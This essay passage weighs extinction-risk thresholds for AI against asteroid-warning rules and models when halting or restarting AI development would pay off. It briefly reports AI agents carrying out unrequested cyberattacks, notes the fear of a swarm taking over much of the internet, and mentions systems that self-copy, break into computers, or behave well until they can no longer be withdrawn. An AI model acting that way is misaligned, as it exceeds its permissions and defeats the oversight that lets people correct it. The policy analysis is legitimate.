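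Regulators have fewer experts than the companies, and Koessler and colleagues warn that checking a company's estimate properly may mean producing another one from scratch. Officials may also be reluctant to slow an industry when their government wants it to win. Koessler and colleagues still think regulators have the best claim to set risk limits. They suggest having a different assessor evaluate each stage of an attack, which would make it harder for a company to arrive at the total risk estimate it wants.

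The decision can be divided among several bodies. In the example of the five groups, the 0.1% limit is a judgement about what the public should have to accept, so a public body should set it. Intelligence agencies are best placed to estimate how many groups will try. Independent testers with full access to a model can measure how much it helps those groups, and the developer can then choose the cheapest safeguards that keep the total under the limit. Every text in the table of official rules allows a company to supply all of these numbers itself or leave them out.

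## Which responses fit 0.1%, 1% and 10%?

No government or AI company has published a rule that ties a probability of catastrophe to a response, but astronomers have one for asteroids. Two groups that the UN endorsed in 2013 apply it. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and space institutions that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to work out how to deflect them. The thresholds below come from their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017).

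| Response | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| SMPAG starts planning possible space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |
| Governments start planning preparations on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |

The 1% threshold for warnings is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. The 20-metre limit reflects the surprising damage from an asteroid of about 18 metres that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013.

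Mission planning starts at a tenth of the probability that triggers planning on the ground because it needs more lead time. Officials can draw up an evacuation plan fairly quickly, but a spacecraft sent to measure an asteroid may need decades of warning. A slow response has to begin while the danger still looks unlikely. All three responses also cost little, and none of the thresholds commits anyone to launching a spacecraft or evacuating a city.

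### The asteroid that crossed 1%

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Three centres calculated its orbit independently, and the International Asteroid Warning Network notified the UN when all three put the chance of impact above 1% (IAWN, 2025). Its notice of 29 January 2025 gave a 1.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

Two days later SMPAG decided it was too early to act. The asteroid was between 40 and 90 metres across, so it might not have met the 50-metre condition. The agencies had already been practising for such a case. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), they had met every week since August to plan a response to an imaginary asteroid, including the cost of deflecting it and what to tell the public. In early February the chance that the real asteroid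 would hit Earth rose to 1.9%. Before the end of the month, new observations had shown that it was not a threat.

The estimated probability of an asteroid impact often rises before it falls to zero. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide. If early measurements put the asteroid somewhere on a line 980,000 km long that crosses the Earth, with every point equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 670,000 km with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 1.9%. The next improvement usually leaves the Earth off the line, because about 76 of every 77 asteroids with a 1.3% chance of impact will miss.

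Estimates of AI risk don't sharpen like this. The asteroid's path was already fixed, and each night's observations measured it more precisely, but the outcome of building superintelligence depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet. The three orbit centres also used the same physics and could check one another's calculations, whereas eight weeks of debate in 2023 left AI sceptics and worried experts almost as far apart as before. A government that warned about AI at 1% and then waited for the number to settle might wait for decades, so its response has to make sense even if the estimate stays near 1%.

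### Limits people have proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is one of the few experts to propose a numerical limit. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million a year. He reasons that the acceptable chance of extinction must then be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast with Russell gives the one in 100 million figure as an annual limit.

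Both steps of his argument are shaky. The American guideline for damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, a thousand times looser than his starting point. He then requires extinction to be only 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 5,000 people, extinction would kill about 1.6 million times as many, so it would have to be 1.6 million times rarer to keep expected deaths equal. Correcting both steps gives a limit of about 1 in 16 billion a year. His figures are therefore looser than his reasoning implies, if that reasoning can be extended so far beyond the accidents it was meant for.

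Russell also says today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Given his limits, that implies a current risk of 0.1% a year. A 10% risk over a decade would be about 1% a year, ten times higher.

A participant in an online forum debate proposed a far looser limit, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models. They argued that AI might help prevent other disasters and might cure ageing. Another participant answered that this meant 800,000 expected deaths per model generation. The next table puts the proposals on the same scale, assuming one new generation a year.

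| Proposed limit on extinction risk | Over ten years | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's stricter figure, 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 million | 82 |
| Russell's looser figure, 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 10 million | 820 |
| The forum proposal, 1 in 10,000 per generation | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because the forum participant counted AI's benefits and Russell didn't. A 1% risk over the decade would still exceed every limit in the table.

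Russell has recently left it to governments to choose the threshold. NDTV reported that he asked them at an AI summit to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

### Calls to stop that name no number

Most people who want to slow or stop AI development don't say what probability would satisfy them. They set some other condition.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it "safely and controllably", and until the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Requiring public buy-in makes consent a condition, which a limit on probability alone does not. Requiring scientific consensus still involves a limit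 on probability, because scientists would have to agree on how low the risk must be. If consensus meant that nine in ten experts put the risk below 1%, the ban could continue long after the median estimate had fallen to 0.1%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding would kill everyone. Someone who believes that doesn't need a threshold, because the risk would exceed any limit a government might choose until the techniques and understanding changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by their colleagues at MIRI, starts from a weaker premise and calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. It doesn't give a lower figure that would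 be acceptable. Two of those colleagues, Barnett and Scher (2025), argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a halt should last until researchers have "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that two developments persuaded him: AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His condition for continuing is that safety work keeps pace with AI's abilities and that outside evaluators, working inside the companies, can confirm it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when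 models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

In November Amodei added specific waiting periods to the plan. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) adds in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

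In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is dismayed by the 14-day offer and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six of the voluntary 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, far less than the year or two that Amodei says would make the difference. Six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, which might be enough by Amodei's own reasoning. Even that figure is optimistic, because older models could keep helping with the research during each wait.

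Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to Fortune (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

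It is easy to check whether a department has staff and rules, but hiring people doesn't by itself make AI safer, so the pause could end with the risk still at 10%. The permanent ban would stay in force unless Congress repealed it, even if researchers proved that they could build superintelligence safely.

Russell's advice to the US Senate, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), was easier to apply than either. He proposed that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, and that a regulator should immediately withdraw any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. A regulator can observe both kinds of behaviour without estimating a probability. The withdrawal rule would catch agents like OpenAI's, but not a system that behaved well until nobody could withdraw it.

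### What four approaches imply

The next table applies four approaches to three levels of risk. Each percentage is the chance of extinction over the next decade if AI development goes ahead. The industrial limit is the British ceiling on a nuclear plant's risk to its neighbours. Jones's cutoffs are for a risk aversion of 2. His spending figures include all ten years of cost, and the published figures are in brackets. Bostrom's model includes only people alive today, uses the world's actual death rate, and has safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

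| Extinction risk | Industrial limit | Jones's cutoffs | Jones's spending model | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At the ceiling: go ahead with every reasonable precaution | Go ahead | 0% of GDP a year (0%) | Launch now |
| 1% | 10 times the ceiling: reduce the risk or stop | Go ahead | 0% of GDP a year (15.8%) | Launch now |
| 10% | 100 times the ceiling: reduce the risk or stop | Refuse if AI only makes people rich, go ahead if it also doubles lifespans | 15.8% of GDP a year (40%) | Wait nearly 4 years |

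At 0.1%, none of the approaches calls for a halt, though the British rule would still require cheap precautions.

At 10%, the four approaches agree more than they seem to. Jones's cutoff permits a 10% risk for the sake of longer lives, but it doesn't rule out waiting four years first or spending heavily on safety in the meantime. None of the four gives a reason to launch immediately if a few years' work would make the launch much safer.

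The approaches differ most at 1%. The British ceiling applies however useful the plant is, so the electricity it generates can't justify exceeding the limit. Jones and Bostrom allow AI's benefits, above all longer life, to offset the risk. The promise of longer life makes a large difference, as a rough count of deaths shows. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year halt would mean 62 million people died who could have been saved. To save more lives than that, the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction enough to prevent more than 62 million expected deaths.

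| Extinction risk | Expected deaths | Share of the risk a one-year halt must remove if AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | Impossible | 76% |
| 1% | 82 million | 76% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 820 million | 7.6% | 0.8% |

Expecting a tenth of the medical benefits from AI has the same effect on the case for a halt as believing the risk is ten times higher. Two people who both put the risk at 1% can therefore disagree about a halt as sharply as two people who put it at 1% and 10%, and a better forecast of the risk wouldn't settle the first pair's disagreement.

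If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival should wait about 22 years if the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%, seven months if it is 1%, and not at all if it is 0.1%. Weighing the future heavily makes a great difference at 10% but surprisingly little at 1%, provided the other dangers are that large.

At 0.1%, the right response is concern and every precaution that takes little time or money. A 1% chance justifies delaying a model for tests that would remove much of its risk, but the case for a long halt is weak unless the medical benefits promised from AI are mostly hype or the people exposed have a right to refuse the risk.

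The asteroid scale adds another response at 1%, which is to prepare for drastic action without taking it yet. For AI, this would mean building what Barnett and Scher call an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop development on demand, including ways to track the specialised chips that AI needs. They argue that even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to order one. Like a mission to an asteroid, an off switch takes years to prepare, and it gets harder to build as chips spread to more places. A government that doesn't start until the estimate reaches 10% could be unable to halt development.

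### A halt at 10%

MIRI's draft agreement is detailed enough to test against the 10% row. Countries that join, led by the United States and China, would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars.

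The limit on training is a tenth of the one in Sanders's bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so developers could not train another like it under the agreement but could under the bill. Better algorithms would soon make either limit ineffective on its own. They have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year, and at that rate a run of 10^24 operations would achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today. MIRI therefore wants to restrict some research on algorithms too, though it admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough for governments to check on them.

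The next table uses the rule for waiting from Bostrom's model to show how far a halt would have to reduce a 10% risk to be worthwhile. The second column gives the threshold the risk must fall below for the halt to benefit people alive today, and the third gives the threshold for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The last column shows what the risk would be if safety work removed a tenth of it each year.

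| Length of halt | Risk must fall below, for people alive today | Risk must fall below, for humanity's survival | Risk after the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9.7% | Just under 10% | 9.5% |
| 2 years | 8.6% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| 5 years | 6.5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 years | 2.9% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 20 years | Impossible | 8.2% | 1.2% |

A halt of up to five years passes both tests. For people alive today, a ten-year halt narrowly fails, and a 20-year halt fails even if it removes the whole risk, because more than 10% of them would die of other causes during it. MIRI wants to be ready for a halt lasting decades. Justifying that at a 10% risk requires giving weight to future generations or doubting that superintelligence would end ageing. The argument that even a 10% risk is unacceptable supports a halt, but doesn't by itself support one lasting decades.

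Rivals limit how long a halt can last. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the head of every leading AI company wants to disarm, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. Countries have a similar problem. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years if China stopped too.

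The six-month American halt in the table passes by only 0.2 percentage points. Suppose a less careful developer's system would carry a 12% risk. The halt would then do more harm than good to people alive today if it had more than about a 7% chance of handing that developer the lead. For a two-year halt by both countries, the threshold is 13%. With margins this thin, a lone American halt would be a gamble at a 10% probability of catastrophe, unless the government used the six months to bring others in. Sanders's bill makes international agreements and export controls part of American policy, but its pause would start at once and wouldn't depend on them.

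A global halt could last longer, but someone would have to enforce it. MIRI proposes starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then allowing countries to go further to disrupt a project that continued. A halt meant to remove two or three percentage points of risk could easily do more harm than good if it started a war between nuclear powers.

### Where to put the restart line

A rule that stops development when the risk exceeds 10% also needs to specify when development may resume. The restart test has to use the risk that would follow if development resumed, not the total risk during the halt. A working halt might lower the total risk from 10% to 2% on the day it begins, because nobody is building anything. If the rule allowed a restart whenever the total risk was below 10%, development would resume, the risk would return to 10%, and the government would have to stop it again.

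AI development should restart at a lower level of risk than the level that justifies halting it. In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a halt that starts at 10% is worth continuing until the risk falls to 6.7%. That takes nearly four years and improves people's chance of a long life by a net 0.6 percentage points or so. But governments first have to find the chips, train inspectors and persuade other countries to join. If this setup did as much harm as an extra 0.6 points of risk, a halt would be only just worth starting at 10% and not worth starting at 9%. A halt already under way would still be worth continuing at 9%, because the setup would already be done.

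Errors in the estimate are another reason for a gap. Suppose a panel's estimates are typically three points too high or too low. If it puts the risk of resuming at 9%, there is more than a one-in-three chance that a fuller review would put it above 10%. To reduce that chance to one in twenty, the estimate would have to be about 5%. A gap also keeps companies from having to stop and start whenever the panel's estimate moves by a point. IAWN notifies the UN when an asteroid's impact probability rises above 1% and again when it falls below, but it can use a single line because a second notice takes almost no effort.

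Restarting is also harder to undo than continuing to wait. Governments can end a halt at any time, but if they end it too soon, developers may train a dangerous system. MIRI points out that inspectors would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive.

The evidence for a restart would have to come from research done during the halt. MIRI suggests that researchers should first have spent years solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It also wants strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments could combine such conditions with a risk threshold and relax the halt in stages. They might raise the limit on training from 10^24 to 10^25 operations once a panel put the risk of catastrophe from doing so below 5%, then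 test the resulting models before raising it again. A staged restart would give researchers stronger systems to study, which they would need if safety work on the old ones had stopped producing results.

The restart line can also be set too low. Suppose that after some years of a halt, there is a 1% chance each year that a secret project builds superintelligence, and that its system would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Each further year of the halt adds half a percentage point of risk. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk of resuming openly, it offsets that increase when the risk is 5%, but not when it is lower. Continuing the halt from that point until the risk falls to 1% would make extinction more likely.
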